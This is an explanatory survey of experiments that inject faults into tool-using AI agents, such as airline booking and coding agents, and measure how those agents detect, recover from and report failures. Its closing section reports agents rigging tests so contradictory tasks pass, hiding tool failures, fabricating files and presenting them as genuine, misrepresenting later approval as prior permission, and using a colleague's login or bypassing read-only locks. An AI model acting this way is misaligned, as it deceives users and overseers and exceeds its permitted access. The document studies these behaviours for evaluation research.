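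The airline sandbox has to handle whatever the agent might reasonably try. If the agent cancels the old booking and makes a new one, the cancelled seat should become available to others, the fare should follow the current rules, and both transactions should appear in the payment records. If the agent sends the same change twice, the sandbox should treat the duplicate as the real tool would. Some test environments use a language model to simulate the tools, but the model would have to keep all these records consistent throughout the run.

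Restrictions that contain the agent also limit what the experiment can reveal. Kaynar and colleagues' command line accepts only 24 commands and stops each one after 30 seconds. An agent in live use might have more ways to solve or cause a problem. The airline can preserve some of those options by connecting the agent to imitation email and payment services that respond normally and record every request, but send no messages and move no money.

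## What do agents do when their tools fail?

Agents usually notice a fault that comes with an error message, and they can often get past it if it clears quickly. They are much worse at noticing a reply that looks normal but is wrong or incomplete. Results from experiments in 2026 are largely consistent on these points, but they vary widely on how much a fault hurts performance, and they also differ on how much a better model helps.

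### How much a fault costs

Tan and colleagues used AgentChaos to test five agent systems and four language models under 65 fault configurations, measuring the share of problems each system solved on its first attempt. MapCoder, a pipeline in which each agent works on the previous agent's output, lost the most. When it ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell by an average of 48.6 percentage points. Three systems whose agents debate, converse or evolve a solution together lost 18 to 24 points.

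The fifth system, a single agent with tools, lost only 0.87 points. This may be because it calls the model many times and can recover from one bad reply, whereas a pipeline passes each bad reply to the next agent. But Tan and colleagues tested it on SWE-bench Pro, a different benchmark with larger software engineering tasks, which may explain part of the gap. A robust design also gave little protection against persistent faults. When AgentChaos damaged every model reply, losses reached 62 points and the differences between the systems largely disappeared.

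In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, MCP-Injector altered the tools' replies. The experiment used 25 tasks, three agent frameworks and two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. Each combination ran three times in each of three conditions, for 1,350 runs in total, and another language model graded the answers. The average score for completing the task was 8.08 out of 10 without injected faults and 3.23 with them. The agents still finished between 88% and 97% of the faulty runs, so most of the loss came from poorer answers rather than from crashes or timeouts.

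No agent could have avoided all of that loss. About 91% of the faults were permanent and 71% were explicit errors, so agents often could not get back a tool they needed. Scores fell by 97% on a task that depended on live data about games, but by only 19% on unit conversions, which a model can do without a tool. In one run, an agent worked out every conversion from memory. The grader gave it 9.8 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for its choice of tools. Answers like this hide the effect of a fault and would mislead customers wherever the model's memory is out of date, as it would be for air fares.

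Agents coped better in *ReliabilityBench*, where many of the faults clear after a retry. Its 1,280 runs used two older models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping tasks. Agents that followed ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning, acting and reading the result, recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%). Agents that followed Reflexion, which adds a round of self-criticism after a failure, recovered from 35 of 52 (67%). *ReliabilityBench* concludes that simpler agents are sturdier, but if the two designs were equally good at recovering, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eight.

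Recovery also depends on whether the agent gets another chance to obtain what it lost. *When Messages Go Wrong* reports 110 comparable runs of website administration tasks in which the injector deleted a message carrying a tool's result back to the agents. In 82 of them, the agents later received another table of results from the site, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. When the injector instead deleted the final handover of evidence, after the agents had stopped using the site, all 110 runs failed.

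### Announced and silent faults

An *announced* fault comes with an error message or another obvious sign of trouble, such as a reply that never arrives. A *silent* fault produces a reply that looks normal. Kraishan compared the two in 1,920 runs of 24 tasks with six models. A language model judged from each agent's next message whether the agent had treated the tool's reply as a problem. Agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value.

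Even the lower figure may overstate how often the agents detect faults, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs in which the tool had worked properly. If they raise false alarms at the same rate when a value is wrong, the fault itself prompted a report for only about 44% of the wrong values.

*AgentCheck* found a similar gap when it tested five agent configurations ten times on each type of fault. On average, the agents passed about nine of the ten runs when a tool failed to execute properly, but fewer than five when it returned bad data. The weakness predates today's agents. *Tools Fail* (2024) describes early tests in which language models had to do arithmetic with a broken calculator that gave no error messages.

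Wrong values spread because agents use them in later steps. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a test of long tasks with many tools, agents that continued after a silent failure put the invalid value into a later tool call in 42.2% of cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 55.9%. No agent put the text of an explicit error into a later call. In the booking case, an agent that read a change fee of €45 instead of €60 might pass €45 to the payment tool.

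*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how such faults affect whole tasks. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks, each run without faults and with four kinds of fault. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks without faults. It completed 49% when a tool returned an explicit error on the first call and then worked normally, and 5.75% when the first call instead returned a plausible wrong value. In both cases a second call would have returned the right value, but an agent that doesn't suspect a fault has no reason to call again. The completion rates don't show whether the agent had enough information to suspect one.

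Zhu and colleagues also tried a prompt that warned agents that tools might fail and outlined what to do about it, which helped. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then completed 75.5% of tasks with the temporary error and 27.75% with the temporary wrong value. The completion rate of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with the wrong value rose from 6.75% to 43.25%. Agents therefore seem to struggle partly because they do not expect tools to fail. Even with the warning, the nine models recovered from announced faults about 37 percentage points more often than from silent ones.

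Kraishan tested a weaker instruction, one line asking the agent to check briefly after each call whether the result was what it expected. It made no measurable difference. The two results are compatible, because Kraishan tested only two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and the line neither warned of faulty tools nor explained how to recover.

An agent that is too suspicious of its tools would reject correct results. *ToolFailBench* (Soni) tested 19 models on tasks in which a correct tool result contradicted a plausible guess from memory. Among the 17 models that did not call tools indiscriminately, the typical model ignored the tool's result in about 12% of finance tasks and under 1% of cybersecurity tasks. To an agent, a surprising but correct share price can look much like a corrupted one. Developers could therefore end up with an agent that distrusts good tools unless they test it with correct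 but surprising values as well as wrong ones.

Developers also struggle to trace silent faults. Of the faults Tan and colleagues tested with AgentChaos, truncated replies did the most damage, but attempts to diagnose them from the agent's output succeeded only 4.3% of the time. Developers tend to blame the model instead. Records of natural failures probably contain the same mistake, so they may undercount silent faults and overcount reasoning errors.

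### How the error reaches the agent

An agent that receives an error message may not act on it. *Same Error, Different Recovery* tested what 13 open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, did immediately after a failed call. In the first study, which covered six models, the researchers left a temporary error, such as a dropped connection, in the tool's reply, where an agent would normally find it. Five of the models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of these never did. When the researchers moved the same error into a note in the user's message, these five models almost always took the right next step. Whether an agent retries after an announced error therefore depends on the model and on how the harness presents the error.

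After the researchers moved the error and removed the failed call from the record, one model, Llama 3.1 8B, kept calling tools even when no retry could fix the error. Adding "Do not call any tool again" to the note did not stop it in any of 60 cases. Putting the note in a new user message after the failed call stopped it in 59 of 60.

The researchers then built the better arrangement into the software that runs the model. On ToolMaze tasks with explicit errors, this raised the success rate by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks. The software had to recognise each error from its wording, and it gave the right advice for only about 30% of ToolMaze's explicit errors. In a small test where a data service refused access, a coding agent with the change reported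 the refusal in all 12 runs. Without the change, it sometimes wrote a made-up result file instead.

Software can also turn a silent fault into an announced one. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes a program that adds a notice to a faulty reply, listing what is wrong and which tools might help. On 80 difficult ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, the program raised the success rate of four DeepSeek and Qwen models from 10.9% to 28.1%, according to *Same Error, Different Recovery*. But somebody has to specify in advance what a correct reply looks like, and the models still failed most of the tasks.

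In a fault-injection experiment, the wording and position of an error are part of the fault. The airline could inject the same timeout through two harnesses that word or place the error differently and get different conditional failure rates from the same model.

### Does the model or the surrounding software matter more?

Tan and colleagues concluded that an agent system's robustness depends on its design, not on the model's capability. They reported that the systems ranked in the same order with all four models. Their HumanEval figures support only part of this claim.

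| System | Design | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder | Pipeline | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| MAD | Debate | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| AutoGen | Conversation | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| EvoMAC | Evolution | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

The numbers are average losses in percentage points. MapCoder lost the most with every model, which is good evidence that its pipeline is fragile. The order of the other three systems depended on the model. MAD, for example, was the second most fragile system with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the least fragile with GPT-5.2.

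The evidence from MCP-Injector is weaker. Under faults, agents built on one framework lost about 0.9 points more than agents built on LangChain, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference nearly included zero. The agents that lost more also faced more faults, 8.6 per run compared with 2.3 for the LangChain agents. MCP-Injector describes the effect of the framework as suggestive.

In the same experiment, the 120-billion-parameter model kept no larger a share of its score under faults than the 20-billion-parameter one, though the uncertainty was wide enough to allow a modest effect in either direction. The larger model also encountered more faults per run, 4.6 against 3.9. Above all, the two models scored about the same without faults, 8.37 and 8.13 on the runs they completed, so the experiment hardly compared a good agent with a poor one.

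In *When Messages Go Wrong*, changing how the agents were connected rescued between 19% and 27% of failed runs, while changing the model rescued less than 5%. In the best arrangement, the agent that gathered the evidence sent it to a checking agent and sent a copy directly to the agent that made the final decision. The injector altered only the message to the checking agent, so the decision-maker still received the original evidence. When the fault occurred before the agents made the copy, the advantage shrank to less than one percentage point. In a smaller follow-up test, no run succeeded when the fault affected every path. A second path is useful, but the result provides little information about models because they cannot use evidence they do not receive.

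The extra path cut the overall failure rate from about 95% of runs to 32%, but the share of runs that failed silently barely changed, from 17.6% to 16.6%. About half of the remaining failures were therefore silent.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether size had an effect across six open models. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in task completion when there were no faults, but only 4.9 points in recovery from faults. These estimates are rough because the six models came from four developers and differed in more than size.

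Kraishan compared three models with versions that reason at length before acting, and found that the reasoning versions recovered about as often as the others. They treated a faulty reply as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often.

Most of these models are older or smaller than the best of late 2026, which limits what we can conclude about current agents. Zhu and colleagues tested some that are closer, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although newer versions have since replaced these. Their results suggest that the choice of model does matter once an agent expects trouble. Without the warning prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, completed fewer than 7% of tasks with a temporary wrong value. With the warning, Gemini completed 43% and Qwen only 9.5%.

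### When a failed call may have worked

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models and found that what agents do when a tool fails depends on the fault. The tests covered actions that change something, such as charging a card, sending an email or releasing software. When a call to perform such an action times out, a retry may repeat an action that has already happened. Li ran 25,930 tests in a sandbox with six imitation services and counted every action that took effect.

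In one version, the action happened but the reply was lost. Li had told the agents to perform each action exactly once. The strongest models repeated the action in only 0.5% of these runs, because they checked before retrying, while weaker models repeated it in 18%. For faults like this, the choice of model explained more of the variation in duplicates than any other factor.

In another version, the first request took effect after a 90-second delay. An agent that checked immediately found nothing and retried, so both requests went through. The strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of these runs, and in 74% of runs where the network delivered a single request twice.

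Li proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem of late requests. Suppose a request has either disappeared or will take effect in an hour. Until the hour is up, the agent's checks return the same result in both cases. If the agent always finishes the job within ten minutes when the request has disappeared, it must also send a second request when the first is merely late. A better model can't avoid this without a known limit on how long a request may take, unless it leaves the job unfinished and asks a person.

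A tool can prevent duplicate actions by accepting an idempotency key, a label that lets it recognise a repeated request and ignore it. When Li added this option to every action, agents used it in 98% of runs, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Three commercial harnesses made little difference, but a harness that automatically repeated failed calls without telling the model cut the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%.

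Suppose that lost replies and late requests each occur in 1 in 10,000 of the airline's bookings. With one of the strongest models, lost replies would cause about 0.5 duplicate actions per million bookings, and late requests would cause about 56. If the airline injected only lost replies, it would conclude that its agent was very safe and miss a source of harm more than 100 times larger. It would seldom learn about the duplicates from the agent's own reports, because agents in Li's experiment reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something.

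*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* tested the harness separately from the model by replaying 96 saved model responses, so its results don't show how a model would react to a fault. Simpler harnesses repeated an action in 117 of 200 cases involving crashes or repeated requests, while the most complete version did so in none. With only the step that checks the target system for what happened removed, that version still repeated no actions. But in all 100 cases where it crashed just after an action, it could no longer determine whether the action had taken place.

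Repeated actions are the clearest evidence in these experiments of harm beyond a failed task. AgentChaos and MCP-Injector mainly measured unsolved programming problems and poor answers. *When Messages Go Wrong* even counts some correct answers as failures because they lacked supporting evidence. In Kraishan's experiment, a wrong value had little measurable effect on the final state of the environment, though it could change what the agent told the user. That error does serious harm only if someone relies on it, as a customer would if told the wrong day for a flight.

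Duplicate actions also vary in severity, since a company can refund a second charge but can't recall a second email. None of these results estimates how often a fault leads an agent to destroy something irreplaceable.

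## What does a failed fault-injection test prove?

An agent that repeats an injected falsehood has failed the test, but the failure alone doesn't show why. The agent may have seen evidence against the falsehood and ignored it, found the evidence only after speaking, or never looked for it. SSCBench, a benchmark by He and colleagues, is designed to separate these cases. They argue that a developer can claim an agent disregards contrary evidence only from runs in which the agent had that evidence before it spoke. They call this requirement *evidential validity*.

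### Two runs of the same booking

The main example uses the airline fault, in which the booking tool reports success for a change that the injector has suppressed. In Run A, the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed, then looks up the reservation and finds it unchanged. In Run B, the agent looks up the reservation first, receives the unchanged record, and still tells the customer that the flight has changed.

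A test that scores only what the customer heard would give both runs the same score. Run A shows that the agent relied on the tool's message without checking it. Only Run B is evidence that the agent disregards, or misunderstands, a record that contradicts the message. A developer could prevent the mistake in Run A by having the harness require a lookup before the agent replies. That would not help in Run B, where the agent had already done the lookup.

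### Adoption and counterevidence

An agent *adopts* a fault if it relies on the injected falsehood as a fact about the task at least once, whether in a message, a tool call or a handover to another agent. It does not count if the agent uses a doubtful value only to check it.

*Valid counterevidence* is information, visible to the agent, that meets five conditions:

- **Authority.** Its source is at least as authoritative on the point as the source of the falsehood. The reservation record qualifies.
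- **Entity.** It concerns the same thing, in this case the same reservation.
- **Scope.** It concerns the same state or request. A lookup from before the attempted change also shows the old date, but it doesn't contradict a claim that the change has since gone through.
- **Independence.** The injector has not altered it to agree with the falsehood.
- **Sufficiency.** Together with what the agent can already know about the task and its tools, it is enough to contradict the falsehood. Anything only the experimenters know is irrelevant.

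It can be hard to judge whether an agent has seen enough evidence to detect a fault. One fault in the benchmark changes the option listed for an item in a shop order, such as its colour. The shop's product record lists the correct options for every variant, but the agent can use it to identify the false option only if it can tell which variant the customer ordered. An experimenter who assumed that every agent that looked at the product record had seen counterevidence would blame some agents for ignoring a contradiction they could not yet have found.

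He and colleagues then record when four events occur. The step numbers below are made up to illustrate the two runs.

| Time | Event | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| T_F | The agent receives the falsehood | Step 4 | Step 4 |
| T_E | The agent has all the counterevidence it needs | Step 6 | Step 5 |
| T_S | The agent first uses the affected fact, rightly or wrongly | Step 5 | Step 6 |
| T_U | The agent first relies on the falsehood | Step 5 | Step 6 |

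An agent's first use of a faulty report can come before its first faulty reliance on it. An agent that tells the customer "the tool reports success, but I will confirm it" has used the tool's false report without relying on it. He et al. classify runs by whether the counterevidence came before first use, because agents that never adopt the fault have no first faulty reliance to compare it with. The choice made little difference in practice, since first use was also the first faulty reliance in all 101 runs where an agent adopted a suppressed update.

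### What the agents had seen

The experiment used simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. It had 120 cases, 30 for each of four faults, and five model configurations: two DeepSeek models, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The planned fault occurred in 1,189 of the 1,191 runs meant to have one. Three of the models ran each case up to three times, but the main analysis counts only the first run because repeats of the same case aren't independent evidence.

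For two of the faults, the reply that contained the false value also contained evidence against it. One fault changed the return date of a round trip so that it no longer fitted the outbound flight, and agents adopted the wrong date in all 149 runs. The other changed the recorded payment type but not the payment's identifier, and agents adopted the wrong type in 89 of 150 runs. These results are strong evidence about the agents, because noticing the contradiction didn't require looking anything up.

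When an update was suppressed, the agent could discover the problem only by looking up the reservation. Agents accepted the false success message in 101 of 141 runs (72%), compared with the 2% assumed for the airline's agent. The agent had counterevidence before first using the message in only 17 of those 101 runs. It obtained the evidence afterwards in 27 runs and never obtained it in the other 57.

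The models differed greatly in when they looked. This table covers all 141 runs, including those where the agent did not adopt the fault.

| Model | Runs | Counterevidence before first use | Only afterwards | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 30 | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
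| Total | 141 | 57 | 27 | 57 |

Agents adopted the falsehood in all 84 runs where they did not have counterevidence in time, and in 17 of the 57 runs (30%) where they did. A developer who reported the overall adoption rate of 72% as the rate at which agents ignore contrary evidence would overstate it more than twofold.

Even the 30% is an average across models that behaved very differently. GPT-5.6 Luna adopted the fault in one of its 29 runs with timely evidence, while the other models together did so in 16 of 28. DeepSeek-V4-Pro adopted it in every run but never looked at the reservation, so the experiment doesn't show how it would respond to a contradictory record.

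The timing also varied between repeats. Of the 89 combinations of model and case with usable repeats, 11 changed category from one run to another. An experimenter therefore has to check what the agent saw in each run.

Of the 27 agents that looked up the reservation only after relying on the false message, 26 no longer endorsed it by the end. But 14 of the 17 that had the evidence first and adopted the falsehood anyway still endorsed it. Late correction was less reliable for the altered shop orders, where 20 of 32 agents continued to endorse the wrong option. Withdrawing a false statement also doesn't undo what a customer has already done because of it, such as moving a hotel booking to Thursday.

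### Agent, interface or test?

He and colleagues repeated the suppressed updates with four of the models after removing a cue to re-read the reservation. Agents looked it up in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and always after first use. Adoption rose from 76 runs (66%) to all 115. The models and bookings were the same, so the interface caused the increase.

The cue may also have made agents more careful in other ways, but a second check suggests that the counterevidence itself mattered. With two of the models, the researchers made the reservation record agree with the false message, so the agent had no counterevidence to find. Adoption of the false message rose from 47 of 56 runs to all 56.

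Similar problems occur without injected faults. In *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, Roh and Han (2026) studied agents that search a document collection and then choose which passages to open. Some agents answered without opening any. When they added a rule that rejected such answers and told the agent to read first, accuracy on those questions rose by 15 to 20 percentage points with the same model and search tool. A developer who had blamed the wrong answers on poor reasoning might have replaced the model unnecessarily.

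Whether an agent is at fault for skipping a check it could have made depends on the action. According to the tool's description, a success message means the change is saved. If that is false only once in 10,000 bookings, an agent has to make 10,000 lookups to catch one error. A quick lookup is probably worthwhile for a flight change but may not be for a trivial update. Developers need to decide which actions require a check before they treat a missing one as a flaw in the agent.

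Sometimes the evidence against a false tool result is the model's own knowledge. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with corrupted results from three kinds of tool. When search results were plausible but false, the models adopted the falsehood in 68% of cases on average. That figure doesn't prove that they trusted the tool too much, because the purpose of a search is to learn things the model doesn't know. But even on questions the models could answer correctly without a tool, they adopted the false result in 56% of cases. On a smaller set of questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 did so in 33% to 40% of cases.

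The models' reasoning sometimes provides more direct evidence. When a tool for running code returned a wrong number, two Qwen models often noticed a problem but passed the number on anyway. In the runs where they adopted the wrong number, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% to 96% of the time and contained the correct answer 64% to 73% of the time. Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of answers that adopted a falsehood warned the user.

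The interface had a large effect here as well. Six models adopted 40% of the wrong numbers that came from the code tool, but only 1.8% when the same numbers came in the user's message. The agent's ability to use tools also differed between the two setups, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the source.

The right figure for a safety claim depends on what the developer wants to know. To estimate harm, the airline should count every run in which the agent adopted the false information, because a customer with the wrong date is equally inconvenienced whatever the agent had seen. That rate is 72%, though it applies only to the mixture of models and the interface tested. To show that an agent disregards evidence, the developer needs to look at the runs in which the agent had counterevidence in time to use it. If the agent had no way to obtain counterevidence, the test shows only that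 false information can spread through the system, and the tool is what needs fixing.

Even Run B does not prove that the agent lied, since it may have misread the record or overlooked the date. But a false statement is much better evidence of dishonesty when the agent had the correct record in view than when it never looked.

### Can automatic judges tell the difference?

Reading thousands of runs by hand is slow, so experimenters often ask a language model to judge them. He et al. compared several automatic methods with human labels for 120 faulted runs and 40 clean ones. Three reviewers labelled the faulted runs independently, and a fourth settled every disagreement.

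Given the transcript, the tool descriptions and the company's rules, a language-model judge found 56% of the adoptions. It found 83% when the researchers also described the fault and what would refute it. It still identified the exact step of the first faulty reliance in only 49% of cases. An error of one step can matter because it may reverse the apparent order of the mistake and the counterevidence.

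The better-informed judge also mistook the presence of a fault for reliance on it. Of the 20 faulted runs it gave a verdict on in which the agent had not adopted the falsehood, it wrongly reported adoption in 16, compared with 5 of 32 clean runs. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tests judges with labels that are correct by construction, so any flag on a clean run is a false alarm. The results from He and colleagues suggest that clean runs alone are too easy a control. Experimenters also need runs in which the fault occurred and the agent handled it properly.

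Errors were most frequent when the agent never saw counterevidence. An adapted version of AgentRx, a tool for diagnosing agent failures, found 93% of adoptions when the counterevidence came before first use, 90% when it came afterwards and 9% when it never came. The last figure is probably so low because a transcript with no contradiction looks like a successful booking.

If those rates held for the 101 adopted suppressed updates, AgentRx would find about 45 of them, including only about 5 where the agent never saw the evidence. The developer would conclude that agents rarely fail because they didn't check, even though that was the most common pattern.

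Other evidence suggests that locating an error is harder than noticing one. *FALAT* (2026), a method for tracing failures, found the exact decisive step in 46% of failed runs in one set of test cases and 29% in another. By contrast, the judge that Yang and colleagues used for search results only had to determine whether a particular false answer had reached the user, and it agreed with the majority of human labels in 98.5% of 200 audited cases.

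A judge also needs access to the right information. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, ran seven older models on the same tasks with and without a fault, for 1,085 pairs of runs. The fault changed one detail of the agent's first tool call, for example by requesting the weather in Manchester instead of London. The error rate rose 22 percentage points, from 52.4% to 74.5%, according to a program that recomputed the correct results, but only 2.5 points according to a panel of three language-model judges on the same pairs.

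The judges had only short task descriptions, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so they could not know the correct temperature. Human annotators working from the same descriptions had similar trouble. They disagreed with the program on 18 runs, and the recomputed results supported the program in 16 of them and the annotators in none. The airline's check against the database avoids this problem.

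### When a passed test proves little

A good score can also mislead, because the fault may never have reached the agent. In the runs Gurram analyzed, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash executed no tool call in 165 of its 175 runs with a planned fault, so there was usually nothing to corrupt. The model tended to write a tool call and a final answer together, and the harness accepted the answer without running the call. An earlier version of the analysis suggested that the model rejected 95% of injected faults, but Gurram withdrew that interpretation and attributes the result to how the model and harness handled tool calls.

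In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, 55 of the 450 runs in the fault condition (12.2%) received no fault. In 29 of them the agent made no tool call, and in the other 26 the injector selected an intermittent fault that never fired. The paper reports a 60% loss in task score with these 55 runs included and a 67% loss with them excluded. Excluding them can bias the result, though, because whether an agent calls a tool depends partly on the agent and the task.

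A fault can also fire without affecting the result. In the same experiment, one agent scored 10 out of 10 on a task about icons because the fault did not affect the calls the task required. An agent may also finish without using the false information, as happened in five of He and colleagues' runs with altered shop orders. And an agent that suspects a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

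Software engineers have the same difficulty. In *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) planted 122 bugs, one at a time, in the cloud platform OpenStack and observed no failure in 57 of the runs. In six of those runs, the bug never executed, so the experiment did not test the system's response to it. In the other 51, the bug ran without visible effect. OpenStack may have handled the error, the bug may have been irrelevant to the task, or the altered code may have been equivalent to the original. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations, so De Rosa and colleagues report the 51 separately from the six and do not treat every run without a failure as evidence of robustness.

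Undelivered faults would weaken the airline's evidence too. If 12% of its 150 planned runs never delivered the false success message, no failures in the remaining 132 would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 2.3% instead of 2%. If the agent skipped its tools as often as Gemini 2.0 Flash did in Gurram's experiment, only about nine runs would remain, and no failures in nine runs would put the upper limit at 28%.

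## Do broken tools and impossible tasks bring out misconduct as well as mistakes?

An airline agent that believes a false success message and gives the customer the wrong date has made a mistake. Suppose instead that the booking tool rejects the change because the fare doesn't allow it. The agent commits *misconduct* if it then makes the change with a supervisor's password, or if it reads the rejection and tells the customer that the flight has moved. Misconduct here means an act that the agent's instructions or operator would not permit, or a false report of what it did.

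Mistakes and misconduct need different remedies. A required lookup can prevent many mistakes, but such safeguards are less reliable against an agent that works around obstacles, because it may work around them too.

An experimenter has to know what an agent had seen when it wrote a false report before calling the report misconduct. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks such as email and shopping, builds in this requirement. It treats a tool's output as known to the agent only from the following turn, and it doesn't count an honest report of failure as deception. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition: an agent deceives whenever its final report makes its work look more successful than it was. By that standard, an airline agent that innocently repeats a false success message is deceiving the customer.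 In most of the paper's own tests, though, the agent had received an error message or could see that it lacked a necessary tool.

Breaking a rule and lying about it are also separate acts. *The Agent Knew* (2026) describes an agent that was denied an edit to a locked file, worked around the denial, and then disclosed both the denial and the workaround. Another agent stopped a computing cluster, got approval afterward, and presented that approval in its report as prior permission. An experimenter who checked only for false reports would miss the first agent's violation.

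### Tasks with no honest way to succeed

One way to test for misconduct is to remove every honest route to success. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) did this by altering the automatic tests for programming tasks so that they contradicted the written specification. If the specification implied that a function should return 2, for example, the altered test might accept only 3. Because the instructions told agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, an agent could pass only by cheating.

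OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of large software tasks in which one expected result was wrong, and on 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. It cheated on only 2.9% of short programming problems with one wrong expected result. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote programs that detected the tests and returned the expected answers. These rates include only successful cheating, so an agent that tried to cheat and failed would be counted as not cheating.

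Agents cheated less when they had an acceptable way to give up. Zhong and colleagues let them submit a phrase that requested human help and ended the task. On the contradictory software tests, this option reduced the cheating rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, another OpenAI model. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

The wording of the instructions also affected cheating. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest. On the larger software tasks, stricter instructions reduced its cheating rate only from 66% to 54%. These 2025 models are no longer the best available, but the results show that the cheating rate on an impossible task depends on both the model and its instructions.

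Guo and colleagues took the idea for their experiment from fault injection. They gave 11 models 200 tasks in which a tool was broken or missing, or a file didn't contain what the agent needed. The users' requests were harmless and did not encourage lying. The table shows how often a language model judged that the agents had concealed the problem.

| Obstacle | What counted as concealment | Average of 11 models | GPT-5 |
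|---|---|---|---|
| The file reader is broken | Answers without reporting the failure or the real source | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| The file lacks the necessary information | Answers without saying so | 76.4% | 75.0% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Uses the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 42.5% |
| There is no download tool | Doesn't report the failed download | 72.0% | 72.5% |
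| The file to download doesn't exist | Doesn't report that it is missing | 60.7% | 0% |

When the file didn't exist, agents made up a local copy and presented it as genuine in 45% of tasks on average. GPT-5 never did this, though it often wrote a substitute file that it labelled as synthetic. Guo and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 was honest about missing files because OpenAI had trained it against deception. But it was not as honest when the file reader was broken, so a developer who had injected only one of these faults could have reached the wrong conclusion about the model.

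Ordinary instructions can encourage concealment. Many of the tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as a multiple-choice letter, which left no obvious place to report a problem. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three models, the share of runs in which the models concealed the problem fell from 88–95% to 48–73%. Telling the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual also reduced concealment, but the same three models still concealed problems in 25–50% of runs.

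An explicit error message seems to discourage agents from inventing data. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), some tools withheld a value for lack of permission but marked the reply as successful. Agents asserted an invented value in 30% to 47% of these cases, depending on their instructions, but in at most 1.2% of cases where a tool reported a server error or a timeout. This seems to conflict with the results for the broken file readers, which returned error messages that agents often failed to mention, but the two studies used different measures. Guo and colleagues counted any definite answer that hid the failure and its real source, even if the agent had found the answer honestly elsewhere, whereas *Fabrication After Tool Failure* counted invented values.

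More recent models vary widely. Zhang and colleagues tested nine of them on 477 tasks that each put the agent under some pressure to mislead the user. They found deception in 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's judged runs, 15.0% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 1.7% of GPT-6 Astra's, but none in 472 runs of Claude Opus 5. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.6% for Opus 5's rate, or about 1.2% if only the 257 original tasks behind the 477 variants count as independent trials.

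Those figures don't isolate the effect of broken tools, because corrupted tools and files were one of six kinds of pressure, which also included orders from an apparent authority and threats to the agent's future. The judge was a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was also one of the models tested. It gave no firm verdict on about 15% of GPT-6 Astra's runs.

One of the tasks shows why developers shouldn't rely on completion scores. A user asked the agent to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the label file was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the label's original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent a printable label. The second agent received the higher completion score.

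### Locked files and forbidden systems

In these tests the agent could fail without breaking any rule, but other experimenters have blocked the permitted route and left a forbidden one open. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, started from 100 recorded coding sessions. They cut each session partway through and had a language model play the user and the tools while the agent under test continued the work.

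In one scenario, the agent's login failed while it was submitting code, and a colleague's working login was in a nearby file. The three models tested used the colleague's login in 1% to 6% of sessions. In another scenario, the agent needed to edit a file that the system reported as read-only. GPT-5.6 Terra bypassed this restriction more often than Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4 Pro.

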